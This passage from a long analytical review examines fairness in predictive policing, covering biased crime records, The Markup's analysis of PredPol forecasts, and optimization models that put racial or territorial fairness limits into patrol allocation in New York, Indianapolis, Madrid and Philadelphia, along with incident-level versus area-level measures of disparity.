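Biased records make the problem worse. In *Layers of Bias*, Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues (2019) argue this about risk scores such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They describe layers of problems, in which a model's statistical fairness depends on the quality of its data. If the data come from a racially biased justice system, the bias can affect both the score and the outcomes researchers use to check it, and may then be impossible to measure. Removing race from the model's inputs does not correct the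 biased records.

This applies to patrol more for some crimes than for others. Victims report most burglaries, but police find most drug offences themselves. Drug records therefore partly reflect where officers have looked, and using them in forecasts can start a feedback loop. MacDonald told The Markup that PredPol advised customers not to forecast drug offences. Four customers did so anyway, including Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 drug predictions. The police chief there did not recall that advice.

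Removing other data that correlates with race may not help much either. Einarsson and colleagues, some of whom work for the software company SoundThinking, tested this on ResourceRouter, the company's patrol product. The model uses about 150 features to estimate the risk of crime in each 250-metre cell during each police shift. The researchers removed features that correlated strongly with race or ethnicity, retrained the model, and repeated this until no remaining feature exceeded their correlation limit or accuracy fell too far. The features they removed most often were poverty rates, median income and the share of rented homes.

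Removing the features did not significantly change accuracy in any of the four cities the researchers studied. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random cell and shift with a crime than to one without. The researchers suggest that accuracy did not change because the remaining features may contain the same information as the removed ones, in which case the software may still send patrols to the same places. They did not report how patrols were distributed across racial groups before and after the change, which would show whether patrols had become fairer.

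They do not think an unequal result would necessarily be discriminatory. They argue that if crime really is higher where one ethnic group is concentrated, and forecasting crime is a legitimate police task, it would be a mistake to delete crime data merely because it correlates with race.

*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025), a philosophy paper, tests this defence with two imaginary algorithms. One forecasts crime from historical records, while the other detects crimes as they happen from camera recordings. Both send police to the same minority neighbourhoods, yet the forecast seems more troubling. The paper argues that this is because past crime data are useful evidence about future crime only because structural injustice has shaped where crime occurs, whereas a recording of a robbery would be evidence of that robbery even in a just society. This is a reason to object even to accurate forecasts.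 The objection is less useful to a police commander, because residents would see the same number of officers under either algorithm.

### What PredPol recommended to 38 police forces

The largest investigation of real forecasts used prediction reports that PredPol had left on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021), a news organization that investigates technology, analysed them with Gizmodo. After removing trial periods and other unsuitable data, the reporters had 5.9 million predictions for 38 American police agencies between 2018 and 2021. They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area that averaged about 1,600 residents in this data. In each jurisdiction, they then compared the 5 per cent of block groups that had the most predictions with the rest.

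In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, these most-targeted block groups had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in eight they had a higher share of White residents. Households earning less than $45,000 a year were overrepresented in 27 jurisdictions, and those earning over $200,000 in eight. In Elgin, Illinois, one low-income housing complex received 2,900 predictions in 29 months, while a mostly White area four miles away received 154. Elgin's deputy police chief called the result "bias-by-proxy".

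The pattern is much weaker across all block groups. For each jurisdiction, The Markup calculated the rank correlation between predictions and each group of residents, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The median was 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents, −0.26 for White residents and 0.27 for households earning less than $45,000. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the trend. In some of them, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks or main roads, and the analysis counted these as predictions for the White and affluent people who lived nearby.

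Averages for block groups can also hide disparities within them. PredPol's boxes were about the size of a city block, so the reporters looked inside 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 66 per cent of them, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block. Among the 46 block groups with a White majority, the figure was 78 per cent. In one such block group in Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block whose residents were almost all Latino. A resident-weighted measure that treated the block group as one area would have attributed most of those predictions to White residents. These 135 block groups were 2 per cent of the total, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

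MacDonald replied that the software had no information about residents. He said any areas that received more predictions did so because their residents reported crime more often than people elsewhere. The company also objected that one department had accidentally generated extra predictions and that the data included undelivered reports, which the reporters said they had already removed. The journalist Jesse Singal called the investigation misleading in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (2022).

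The company's main reply has some merit. The investigation compared predictions with who lived in an area, not with how much crime it had, so its figures show that the forecasts fell unevenly by race and income but not that they were out of proportion to crime. But reporting rates complicate the reply. The Markup cites federal surveys in which victims said they reported only 40 per cent of violent crimes in 2020, and in which White victims were less likely to report violence than Black or Latino victims. If so, reported crime makes the difference in violence between White areas and others look larger than it is.

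The forecasts may not have changed patrols much. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2 per cent of predictions, according to records that may be incomplete. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) later examined 23,631 predictions for the same city and found that fewer than 1 per cent matched a reported crime. Serious crime is rare in any one block during any one shift, so a forecast can identify places with several times the usual risk and still be wrong almost every time. Even so, a success rate this low makes it hard to argue that following the predictions would have protected many victims.

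Some race-blind methods also produce larger racial gaps than others. In their Baltimore simulation, Semsar and colleagues compared the share of police that each method sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. PredPol's method had the smallest gap in 62.5 per cent of scenarios, and kernel density estimation with a long crime history had the largest in 75 per cent. Kernel density estimation with a short history did worst on equality between neighbourhoods. A city that compared only neighbourhoods would therefore have preferred the long history to the short one, even though the long history usually produced a larger racial gap.

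### Who still uses these products

SoundThinking has since taken over PredPol's customers, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*. Its ResourceRouter gives officers new patrol areas each shift. A 15-minute timer and a temporary block on areas they have just visited discourage them from staying too long. In June 2026, SoundThinking announced an "AI layer" that connects the many kinds of data police hold.

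The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after the department's inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. Elgin has stopped using the software, and Pittsburgh's project ended in December 2019. Most of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions in 2021 said they no longer used PredPol.

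Recent assessments are cautious. CrimeSolutions' *Philadelphia (PA) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)* rates that city's programme "Ineffective". One patrol strategy reduced property crime, but violent crime rose under two. A randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. The R Street Institute cites a 2024 review in which only six of 161 studies of place-based prediction met the strictest standard of evidence. The institute advises police to "adopt with caution" and concludes that where forecasting has worked, it is hard to tell what the algorithm added to ordinary hot spot policing.

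The institute prefers risk terrain modelling, which forecasts crime from nearby features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Anyone can inspect the reasons for such a forecast, and it depends less on where police have looked before. But the proxy objection still applies. Einarsson and colleagues expect liquor stores and pawn shops to be concentrated in minority neighbourhoods.

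## The case for putting group limits into the allocation rule

Leaving race out of a forecast does not control which groups the resulting patrols reach. Some researchers therefore propose writing the group outcome into the allocation rule. Planners set a numerical limit on how patrols or stops are divided between groups, and a computer searches for the plan that covers the most crime within that limit. A second search without the limit shows how much crime coverage is lost by imposing it. Elected officials can then decide whether to accept that loss in exchange for the chosen division.

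Wheeler's general defense of the approach is that planners can adjust algorithms to suit their objectives once they say exactly what they mean by fair. News coverage, by contrast, often presents algorithms as racially biased. A commander who plans patrols by hand makes similar trade-offs, usually without stating them.

The argument does not depend on whether crime records are biased, a debate Wheeler considers something of a red herring. If police replaced crime reports with gunshot sensor data, the hot spots would still tend to be in minority neighbourhoods, and extra patrols there would still raise the minority share of stops.

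### A cap on the minority share of stops

Wheeler tested a cap using 12 years of New York violent crime data, divided into his 500-metre cells. A typical hot spot strategy would choose the 20 cells with the most crime. In all but one of these, minorities generally made up at least 95 per cent of the people police had stopped, compared with about 90 per cent across the city. Extra stops in those cells would therefore worsen disproportionate minority contact.

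His solution is a linear program, which finds the highest possible total that respects a set of limits. Let $c_i$ be the predicted number of crimes in cell *i* and $m_i$ the minority share of past stops there. The variable $x_i$ is 1 if police patrol the cell and 0 if they do not. Wheeler bases the limit on how many minority people officers are likely to stop. If extra patrols lead to the same number of stops in every chosen cell, a cap of 80 per cent amounts to

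$$\max \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 20, \quad \frac{1}{20}\sum_i m_i x_i \le 0.80$$

Suppose police can patrol only two of four cells. Cell A has 30 crimes and a minority share of 95 per cent, B has 28 crimes and 93 per cent, C has 20 and 60 per cent, and D has 10 and 40 per cent. Without a cap, police would choose A and B, which have 58 crimes and an average minority share of 94 per cent. If the average share is capped at 80 per cent, the best choice is A and C, which have 50 crimes and an average of 77.5 per cent. A cruder rule that excluded every cell above 80 per cent would leave C and D, with only 30 crimes. The linear program does better because its cap applies to the average, so C's lower share offsets A's higher one.

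In New York, the cells that met the cap contained about 55 per cent as much crime as the cells police would otherwise have chosen. Police would leave an average hot spot with 30 crimes for one with about 17. Even with the cap, the minority share of stops would be about ten percentage points above the minority share of the population.

Wheeler expects full equality with the residential population to require a similarly large trade-off in many cities. He suggests a more modest use, in which a department sets the cap at the existing minority share of stops, which is about 90 per cent in New York. The department could then tell the public that a new hot spot programme should not worsen the current disparity.

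### A penalty inside the forecast

Mohler and colleagues change the forecast rather than the later choice of which cells to patrol. They start from a self-exciting point process and let each cell's background rate depend on its past crime and on how many white, Black and Hispanic people live there.

For each racial group *m*, the researchers calculate the average share of its members who live in a patrolled cell:

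$$p_m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\sum_{g \in K_t} z_g^m}{\sum_{g} z_g^m}$$

Here $K_t$ is the set of cells that police patrol on day *t*, $z_g^m$ is the number of members of group *m* who live in cell *g*, and *T* is the number of days. The researchers then choose the forecast's parameters to maximize

$$\log L - \chi \sum_{m > m'} (p_m - p_{m'})^2$$

The first term, the log-likelihood, measures how well the forecast fits past crimes. The second is a penalty for unequal patrol, and $\chi$ sets its size.

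The researchers set $\chi$ at 100 million, which is less extreme than it sounds. If 1 per cent of Black residents and 0.5 per cent of white residents live in patrolled cells on an average day, the difference is 0.005 and its square is 0.000025, so this pair of groups adds 2,500 to the penalty. Narrowing the difference to 0.1 percentage points would reduce that to 100. The easiest way to narrow it may be to lower the predicted crime rate in cells where many Black residents live, even if the crime records do not support a lower rate.

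Mohler and colleagues fitted the model to Indianapolis crimes from 2012 and tested it on 2013, separately for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Without the penalty, Black residents got 1.5 to 2.5 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Hispanic residents got two to four times as much. The penalty made patrol close to equal for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary Black and Hispanic residents still got 20 to 35 per cent more than white residents. It also shifted the hot spots towards downtown and towards mostly white areas in the north and south of the city.

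The loss of accuracy from the penalty varied widely by type of crime. The researchers measured accuracy by dividing the share of crimes that fell in the chosen cells by those cells' share of the land. The forecast without the penalty scored 30 to 250 per cent higher. Both versions covered 50 cells a day, so the penalized one captured between 29 and 77 per cent as much crime. It still scored at least six, meaning its cells had at least six times as much crime as randomly chosen cells would. Mohler and colleagues note that human analysts scored below three in an earlier field trial, but the trials used different maps and crimes, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

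They do not claim that the penalized forecast is always fairer. If biased arrests have inflated recorded crime in minority areas, the penalty loses less accuracy than it appears to, but if residents of those areas really suffer more crime, it takes protection away from victims. A real difference in crime seems the more likely explanation for the four crimes in this test, because records of them depend much more on victims' reports than records of drug offences do. PredPol, which Mohler co-founded, rejected a similar change because it would have reduced protection for victims.

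In *An example of soft constraints in linear programming*, Wheeler compares this penalty with his own cap. He expects them to produce similar plans but prefers the cap, because a planner using the penalty has to experiment with its size. A city council can interpret a cap of 80 per cent but not a penalty of 100 million. He also prefers to change how police use a forecast rather than the forecast itself. This keeps the best available estimate of where crime will occur separate from the decision about how far to follow it.

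A planner can repeat the calculation under many different limits and plot the results. The plot may show that tightening the limit reduces the expected benefit only slightly up to a point, and much more beyond it. Wheeler illustrates this with a simulated choice of tax returns to audit. In the best unrestricted choice, 88 per cent of audits found fraud. Requiring 90 per cent reduced the expected return by less than 1 per cent, but the losses became severe above about 91 per cent.

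Einarsson and colleagues tried removing inputs from ResourceRouter instead, partly because of the loss of accuracy in Indianapolis. Their rule targets inputs that both correlate with race and contribute heavily to the forecast. It reduced accuracy very little, but it doesn't limit how patrols are distributed across racial groups, so how much it improves fairness is unknown.

### Balancing crime and contact in Madrid

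Liberatore and colleagues describe their 2021 model as the first for drawing beats that explicitly considers racial fairness. The model assigns each area to one or more beats and decides how many minutes of patrol the area gets. Travel between areas uses up part of every shift. The model scores each plan on two criteria:

$$W_s = \min_i \frac{\text{time}_i}{\text{demand}_i}, \qquad W_c = \min_p \frac{\sum_i d_{ip}\,\text{time}_i}{\text{goal}_p}$$

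Territorial fairness, $W_s$, is the ratio of patrol time to demand in the worst-served area. An area's demand is its share of crime multiplied by the total time available. Racial fairness, $W_c$, is the ratio of police contact to its goal for the group furthest below that goal. A group's goal is its share of the population multiplied by the total time available. Here $d_{ip}$ is the share of area *i*'s residents who belong to group *p*.

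Suppose officers have 100 minutes to divide between two areas with 1,000 residents each. East has 60 per cent of the thefts, and half its residents belong to a minority. West has 40 per cent of the thefts, and a tenth of its residents belong to the minority. Patrol that follows crime gives East 60 minutes and West 40, so territorial fairness is 1. Under the model, minority residents receive 34 of those minutes and everyone else receives 66. The minority is 30 per cent of the population, so the goals are 30 and 70 minutes, and racial fairness is 66/70, or 0.94. Giving each area 50 minutes raises racial fairness to 1, but East then gets 50 of the 60 minutes that match its share of thefts, and territorial fairness falls to 0.83.

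To combine the criteria, a planner chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the model minimizes

$$Z = \lambda\,\frac{W_s^+ - W_s}{W_s^+ - W_s^-} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{W_c^+ - W_c}{W_c^+ - W_c^-}$$

The plus signs mark the best score on each criterion, and the minus signs mark the best score still possible when planners optimize the other criterion first. Each fraction is therefore 0 at the plus value and 1 at the minus value.

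Liberatore and colleagues applied the model to central Madrid, a district of about five square kilometres and 150,000 people. They divided it into 111 census districts and its residents into eight groups by region of birth. These groups only partly match race, because a Black person born in Madrid belongs to the Spanish group. The crime data were reported thefts during three shifts on one weekend and the following Monday in October 2012. The researchers planned each shift twice, with two beats and with six, the numbers Madrid's police used.

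The table compares three plans for each case. The first puts territorial fairness ahead of racial fairness, the second reverses the order, and the third is a compromise that sets $\lambda$ at 0.25. Each pair of figures lists territorial fairness first and racial fairness second.

| Shift | Beats | Territorial fairness first | Racial fairness first | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday night | 2 | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.70 |
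| Sunday morning | 2 | 0.57 / 0.36 | 0.31 / 0.57 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| Monday afternoon | 2 | 0.57 / 0.31 | 0.30 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| Saturday night | 6 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.90 |
| Sunday morning | 6 | 0.86 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Monday afternoon | 6 | 0.85 / 0.47 | 0.02 / 0.87 | 0.75 / 0.86 |

The researchers emphasise that giving up about 0.01 of racial fairness, or less, raises territorial fairness by 0.50 to 0.82, but this exaggerates the gain because the comparison starts from plans that gave territorial fairness no weight. In each of these plans, at least one area got no patrol. Many plans can have the same racial fairness, and the solver, the software that searches for the best plan, was not set to favour one that served every area. Compared with the best plan the researchers found at the same level of racial fairness, the gain is 0.17 to 0.21 with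 two beats and 0.65 to 0.77 with six.

A force that already sends patrols where crime is high needs to know how much territorial fairness it would lose by improving racial fairness. Moving from the plan that puts territorial fairness first to the compromise reduces the worst-served area's score by 8 to 12 per cent and raises racial fairness by 57 to 84 per cent. On these figures, Madrid could greatly reduce the imbalance between groups with a modest loss of territorial fairness.

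All the figures in the table are provisional because the researchers stopped each search after an hour, before the solver could prove it had found the best plan. The very low territorial scores for six beats when racial fairness comes first may partly reflect unfinished searches, which would make the gains from compromise look too large. The comparison with Madrid's existing beats is more reliable. The solver found the best possible patrol times for those beats in less than a second, and even so, the new plans did better on both criteria.

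Liberatore and colleagues accept that taking patrols away from high-crime areas poses an ethical dilemma, but they argue that it arises only when planners look at the short and medium term. Racial inequality in policing can lead to protests and riots, which may bring more crime later. Counting these effects could justify giving racial fairness more weight, but the researchers leave estimating them to future work.

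### Adding officers' workload

In 2023, Liberatore, Camacho-Collados and Quijano-Sánchez added a workload score, which measures fairness to officers, in *Towards social fairness in smart policing*. They multiply the time officers spend in each area by its crime risk, compare each beat's total with an equal share, and use the lowest ratio as the score. The new model maximizes a weighted sum of this score and the territorial and racial scores.

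They also made the model easier to solve by assigning each area to exactly one beat and counting travel as patrol, since a passing officer may also deter crime. With these changes, the solver found the best plan in all 45 Madrid runs. The new plans again outperformed the existing beats on nearly every comparison, and matched them on the balance between racial and workload fairness on Saturday night.

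When planners gave workload fairness no weight, it fell to its worst level, but even a small weight brought it close to its best without noticeably reducing the other scores. A department therefore has little reason to leave it out.

The researchers also generated 30 artificial maps, each with 100 areas, one majority group and one minority group. They measured the strength of each trade-off on a scale where 0 means that a single plan can achieve the best possible result on both criteria. The trade-off between territorial and racial fairness averaged 0.08, with a maximum of 0.16. It was stronger on maps where the minority lived in the areas with the most crime. The degree of segregation alone had no significant effect.

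### An equal chance of detection

The models for Indianapolis and Madrid take crime records as given. Elzayn and colleagues consider police who know only about the offenders they catch and must learn how much crime each district has while they patrol. They limit how much an offender's chance of being caught can differ between districts, so their limit cannot equalize detection between racial groups who live in the same district.

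In each round, the algorithm assigns officers, observes how many offenders they catch, updates its estimate of crime in each district, and calculates the best allocation that meets the limit under the new estimates. Elzayn and colleagues assume that each officer catches one offender as long as any remain. So if ten officers catch seven people, the district had seven offenders that day, but if they catch ten, it had at least ten and perhaps many more. The algorithm records the ten as a minimum, because treating it as a full count would underestimate crime in lightly policed districts and could start a feedback loop.

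This requires an assumption about how crime varies from day to day. Elzayn and colleagues prove that without one, any algorithm guaranteed to find a fair allocation must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn. Their algorithm assumes that daily crime counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. This distribution fitted the Philadelphia data well.

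They tested the algorithm on reported crimes in 21 Philadelphia police districts from 2006 to 2016. The city averaged 564 reported crimes a day, including 43.5 in one district and 11.4 in another. In a 2,000-round run with 500 officers, the algorithm settled on a nearly optimal fair allocation well before the end. It underestimated crime in every district, but by similar proportions, so the allocation was still close to the right one.

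The researchers define the price of fairness as the expected number of offenders caught without the limit divided by the expected number caught with it. A price of 1 means that the limit doesn't reduce the expected number caught. Without reducing that number, they could keep every district's detection chance within four percentage points of the others with 400 officers, and within ten points with 50.

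The result for 50 officers is less impressive than it looks, because so few officers can catch at most about 9 per cent of the day's offenders. A ten-point tolerance would therefore allow one district to have no detection at all while another had slightly more than the average. The result for 400 officers is more meaningful, but it depends on the assumption that officers find offenders whenever there are any. Under that assumption, police can move from one busy district to another without catching fewer people, so detection can be equalised with very little loss overall.

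If officers stopped people at random, the same limit could greatly reduce the number of offenders caught. In the earlier example of North (10,000 residents, 60 offenders) and South (30,000 residents, 40 offenders), the limit puts 5 of the 20 officers in North and 15 in South. If each officer makes one stop, together they catch 0.05 offenders on average. Sending everyone to North would catch 0.12, so the limit reduces the catch by 58 per cent. Real officers are somewhere between these extremes, so the Philadelphia figures probably understate the reduction.

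### Why the price was steep in New York and small in Madrid

When patrol follows crime, the gap between a minority's share of patrol time and its share of the population is

$$\sum_i (r_i - s_i)\, d_i$$

where $r_i$ is area *i*'s share of crime, $s_i$ its share of residents and $d_i$ the minority share of those residents. In the example of East and West, this is (0.6 − 0.5) × 0.5 + (0.4 − 0.5) × 0.1, or 0.04. This matches the minority's 34 minutes of patrol, which is 4 more than its goal.

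The gap is zero if every area has the same mix of residents or if crime per resident is the same everywhere, even in a segregated city. It becomes large only when groups live apart and the minority lives where crime per resident is high. This explains why the overlap between minority residence and crime predicted the trade-off on the artificial maps, while segregation alone did not.

This overlap was extreme in New York's hot spots. Suppose the 20 hottest cells each have a minority share of 95 per cent, and the best alternatives have 70 per cent. If every cell produces the same number of stops, police would have to replace 12 of the 20 to bring the average down to 80 per cent. Replacing one hot spot with another would not help, because nearly all of them have the same share. In Madrid, planners could move patrol time between neighbouring areas with different mixes of residents and still cover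 many of the places where thefts occurred. Liberatore and colleagues expect smaller gains in more segregated places.

Segregation does not explain the whole difference. Wheeler studied 12 years of violent crime across a whole city, while Liberatore and colleagues studied thefts in one central district during three shifts. Wheeler's program includes or excludes entire cells, but the Madrid model can shift a few minutes at a time. The New York figure also measures lost crime coverage across the chosen hot spots, whereas the Madrid figure measures lost service in the worst-served area. The two figures therefore do not show that fairness requires giving up four or five times as much in New York.

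Ryzhov, Carlsson and Zhu (2025), in *Individual and group fairness in geographical partitioning*, show how much travel full parity can add on a segregated map. They divide a region into service zones that each have the same mix of groups as the whole region, and they assign people to zones only by where they live. Mathematicians had known since 1951 that such divisions exist, but not how to compute them. Ryzhov and colleagues found a way to calculate the one that requires the least travel.

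Ryzhov and colleagues applied it to part of Los Angeles with 78 school district offices and seven demographic groups. Parity significantly increased travel costs for every group, including disadvantaged ones, and segregation could split a zone into separate pieces. Recognizing fewer groups would reduce travel costs for everyone. If police beats were drawn this way, a shortage of officers in one beat would affect all groups in proportion to their numbers, but a car covering scattered pieces of a city would spend much of its shift driving between them.

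A low price can also conceal who pays it. Wheeler gives an example of choosing five sites for a public service in Dallas. The plan with the shortest average journey had white residents travelling 3.25 miles and minority residents 3.6 miles. To make the plan fairer, he minimized

$$W + M + |W - M|$$

where *W* and *M* are the average distances for white and minority residents. White residents' average journey rose to about 3.5 miles, while minority residents' hardly changed. Wheeler thinks the trade-off is probably worth it. However, the formula always equals twice the larger of the two distances. As long as minority residents travel further, it ignores any increase in white residents' journeys, however small the benefit to minority residents. A city that counted both groups' journeys might reject the plan.

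### Residents, visitors and the people police stop

The racial score in both Madrid models and the penalty in Indianapolis are resident-weighted measures, which assume that patrol in an area applies equally to everyone who lives there. This assumption is most clearly wrong where many of the people on the street are visitors.

On Sunday mornings, the Madrid census district with the most theft hosted a flea market, and one of the six beats in the compromise plan concentrated on the area around it. The model counts that patrol time as contact with the people who live there, an average of about 1,350 per census district, and none of it as contact with stallholders or shoppers from elsewhere. If 10 per cent of local residents were born in Africa, but 40 per cent of the people officers question at the market were, the model would still count an hour of patrol as six minutes of contact with the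 African-born group. Saturday night's patrols raise the same problem, since thefts were concentrated around bars and clubs.

Optimization can make this error worse because it favours plans with high scores, including those that score well only because the measure is wrong. In Indianapolis, the penalty moved hot spots towards downtown, where many people on the street presumably live elsewhere. If officers there mostly stop Black visitors, the plan could satisfy the penalty and still increase the Black share of stops. Mohler and colleagues had no data on stops, so they could not check this.

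Wheeler's cap avoids the flea market mistake because it is based on the people police stopped in each cell, including visitors. But he averages those stops over each 25-hectare cell, so one that contains both a housing estate and a shopping street gets a single figure. That figure would also be out of date if a new kind of patrol stopped fewer people or chose them differently.

A cap on the minority share does not limit the number of stops either. New York's police sharply reduced their stops, yet the minority share stayed at about 90 per cent. A department that halved its stops with the same minority share would stop half as many minority people but be no closer to an 80 per cent cap. If officers in a mixed cell mostly stop its Black residents, Wheeler's program can send fewer patrols there, but it cannot change whom the remaining officers stop.

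## The case for judging fairness by incident rather than by area

A dispatcher gives each call a priority and sends a car to it, and an officer decides which pedestrians to stop. An area's average response time doesn't show how long each caller waited. On this view, researchers should judge fairness incident by incident, attaching race and income to each call or stop and comparing the people involved. Repasky and colleagues propose this as a next step for their own system.

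The argument applies most directly to dispatch, because each call comes from a particular person. A passing patrol car affects a whole street, so for patrol the relevant incidents are the stops, searches and arrests that result from it.

### Splitting a gap into two parts

Suppose groups A and B each make 100 calls from two areas, North and South. Waits are in minutes.

| Area | A's calls | A's average wait | B's calls | B's average wait | Average for all calls |
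|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 9 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| South | 20 | 6 | 80 | 11 | 10 |
| Both | 100 | 8.4 | 100 | 11.6 | 10 |

Group B waits 3.2 minutes longer than group A, but a location-based equity measure shows no gap because the average wait in both areas is 10 minutes. A resident-weighted measure shows no gap either, because each group's weighted average is 10 minutes however its residents are divided between the two areas.

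A short derivation shows where the gap comes from. Let $a_i$ be the share of A's calls that come from area *i*, and $b_i$ the share of B's calls. Let $\bar y_i$ be the average wait for all calls in the area, and $\bar y_{Ai}$ and $\bar y_{Bi}$ the averages for each group there. A's overall average is the sum of $a_i\,\bar y_{Ai}$ over the areas. Each $\bar y_{Ai}$ equals the area's average plus A's departure from it, $\bar y_{Ai} - \bar y_i$. Writing both groups' averages this way and subtracting A's from B's gives

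$$\bar y_B - \bar y_A = \underbrace{\sum_i (b_i - a_i)\,\bar y_i}_{\text{between areas}} + \underbrace{\sum_i \bigl[\,b_i(\bar y_{Bi} - \bar y_i) - a_i(\bar y_{Ai} - \bar y_i)\bigr]}_{\text{within areas}}$$

The between-area part multiplies each area's average wait by the difference between the two groups' shares of calls there, then adds the results. In the example, this is (0.2 − 0.8) × 10 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 10, or 0. The within-area part compares how far each group's waits are from the area averages, weighted by the group's share of calls in each area. B waits 4 minutes longer than average in North and 1 minute longer in South, so its weighted difference is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6 minutes. A's is −1.6 minutes, so the within-area part is 1.6 − (−1.6), or 3.2 minutes, which is the whole gap.

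A commander who looked only at the equal area averages would miss both the gap between the groups and the difference between the areas. Police reach both groups three minutes sooner in South than in North, but the averages are equal because South has more calls from B callers, who wait five minutes longer than A callers in the same area. The overall gap between the groups is less than five minutes only because most of B's calls come from South.

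The calculation does not show why B waits longer. Dispatchers may give B's calls too low a priority, or B may call about less urgent matters. Supporters of incident-level measurement would therefore compare calls of the same type and priority, which also requires data on individual calls.

Comparing areas can also suggest a group disparity where there is none. Suppose police take an average of 8 minutes to respond to calls in North and 12 in South, each area has 50 calls from each group, and police respond equally fast to both groups within each area. Groups A and B then both wait 10 minutes on average. South's residents in both groups still have good reason to complain about slow service.

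### When area measures are enough

The within-area part can also be written in a form that shows when it disappears:

$$\left(\frac{1}{N_A} + \frac{1}{N_B}\right)\sum_i n_i\, s_i (1 - s_i)\, g_i$$

Here $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the groups' total calls, $n_i$ is the number of calls in area *i*, $s_i$ is A's share of them, and $g_i$ is how much longer B waits than A there. An area adds nothing if all its calls come from one group, since either $s_i$ or $1 - s_i$ is then 0. It also adds nothing if police treat the groups equally there, since $g_i$ is then 0. If every area meets at least one of these conditions, weighting area averages by each group's share of calls gives the right answer.

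This is why comparing areas worked so well in segregated places such as Shaw. Suppose groups A and B make equal numbers of calls overall, and B waits five minutes longer than A in every area. The within-area part of the gap is 5 minutes if every area is evenly mixed, 3.2 minutes if each is split 80 to 20, and about 1 minute if each is split 95 to 5.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proved a general version of this result for lending, where American law often bars companies from asking applicants' race. They tested it on about 17 million mortgage applications that did record race. Weighting each census tract's approval rate by its racial shares understated the gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. By the theorem, this implies that white applicants were, on balance, approved more often than Black or Hispanic applicants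 from the same tracts.

Weighting by neighbourhood shares can also overstate the gap between groups. In one of their examples, the advantaged group makes up 70 per cent of a high-income neighbourhood and 30 per cent of a low-income one. A lender approves more applicants in the high-income neighbourhood but slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each. The true gap in approval rates is 10 percentage points, but the weighted estimate is about 18.

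Labelling everyone by their area's largest group, as Semsar and colleagues did for Baltimore's neighbourhoods, gives a gap of 46 points in the same example. This method can give the wrong gap even when the lender treats neighbours identically. If the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the true gap is 40 points. Weighting also gives 40, but labelling gives 100.

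Gaps between groups within areas can also cancel out overall. Suppose North and South each have 50 calls from group A and 50 from group B. In North, group A waits an average of 8 minutes and group B waits 12, while in South the figures are reversed. Both areas and both groups average 10 minutes, although police treat neighbours unequally in each area. Ryzhov and colleagues define individual fairness as treatment that does not depend on a person's group once location is known, and group fairness as treatment that does not depend on group overall. Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. Researchers can test for both using incident records, but only if the records include location as well as race.

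### Inferring individual outcomes from area figures

Researchers without incident-level attributes often look for a correlation across areas instead. Statisticians call trying to learn about individuals from area totals ecological inference. According to *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026), researchers have known since Robinson's work in 1950 that relationships between areas may not match those between individuals. For example, areas with more Black residents can have longer waits even if Black callers do not wait longer than other callers. Assuming that the two relationships match is called the ecological fallacy.

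The first example produces it if police answer every call in South one minute sooner, so that South averages 9 minutes and North still averages 10. South, which has more calls from B, now has the shorter wait. A straight line through the two averages would predict 10.3 minutes for an area where all calls come from A and 8.7 for one where all come from B. An analyst who took these as the groups' own averages would wrongly conclude that B waits less, when A actually waits 8.2 minutes and B 10.8.

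A cautious alternative is to calculate the full range of answers consistent with the area figures. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) traces this method of bounds to Duncan and Davis in 1953. Suppose an area has 80 calls from A and 20 from B, and police answer 70 of the 100 within ten minutes. Between 50 and 70 of those prompt responses went to A, so A's rate is between 62.5 and 87.5 per cent. B's rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

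Such ranges are often too wide to settle an argument. *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024) reports very wide bounds on the pass-rate gaps it examines, and assumptions about the direction of effects narrowed them only slightly.

*Monotone Ecological Inference* shows that knowing whether certain relationships are positive or negative can sometimes reveal which group does better. For example, if B callers never wait less than A callers in the same area, the within-area part of the gap in response times cannot be negative, so the total gap is at least as large as the between-area part. But area figures cannot confirm that assumption, so whoever makes it has to defend it. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends that researchers routinely test how much their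 conclusions depend on such assumptions.

The resident-weighted measure assumes that everyone within an area receives equal service, an assumption statisticians call the neighbourhood model. Area figures cannot confirm it. Some studies of other industries acknowledge the same limitation. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which audits insurance quotes by zip code, notes that its disparities reflect neighbourhood averages rather than individual pricing decisions.

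### Results that change with the boundaries

The total gap between A and B is 3.2 minutes wherever planners draw the boundary between North and South, but how much of it lies between areas and how much within them depends on the boundaries. If A's and B's callers live on separate streets in both North and South, planners could treat each group of streets as its own area. The four areas would have average waits of 9, 14, 6 and 11 minutes, and the whole gap would lie between areas, although no caller's wait had changed.

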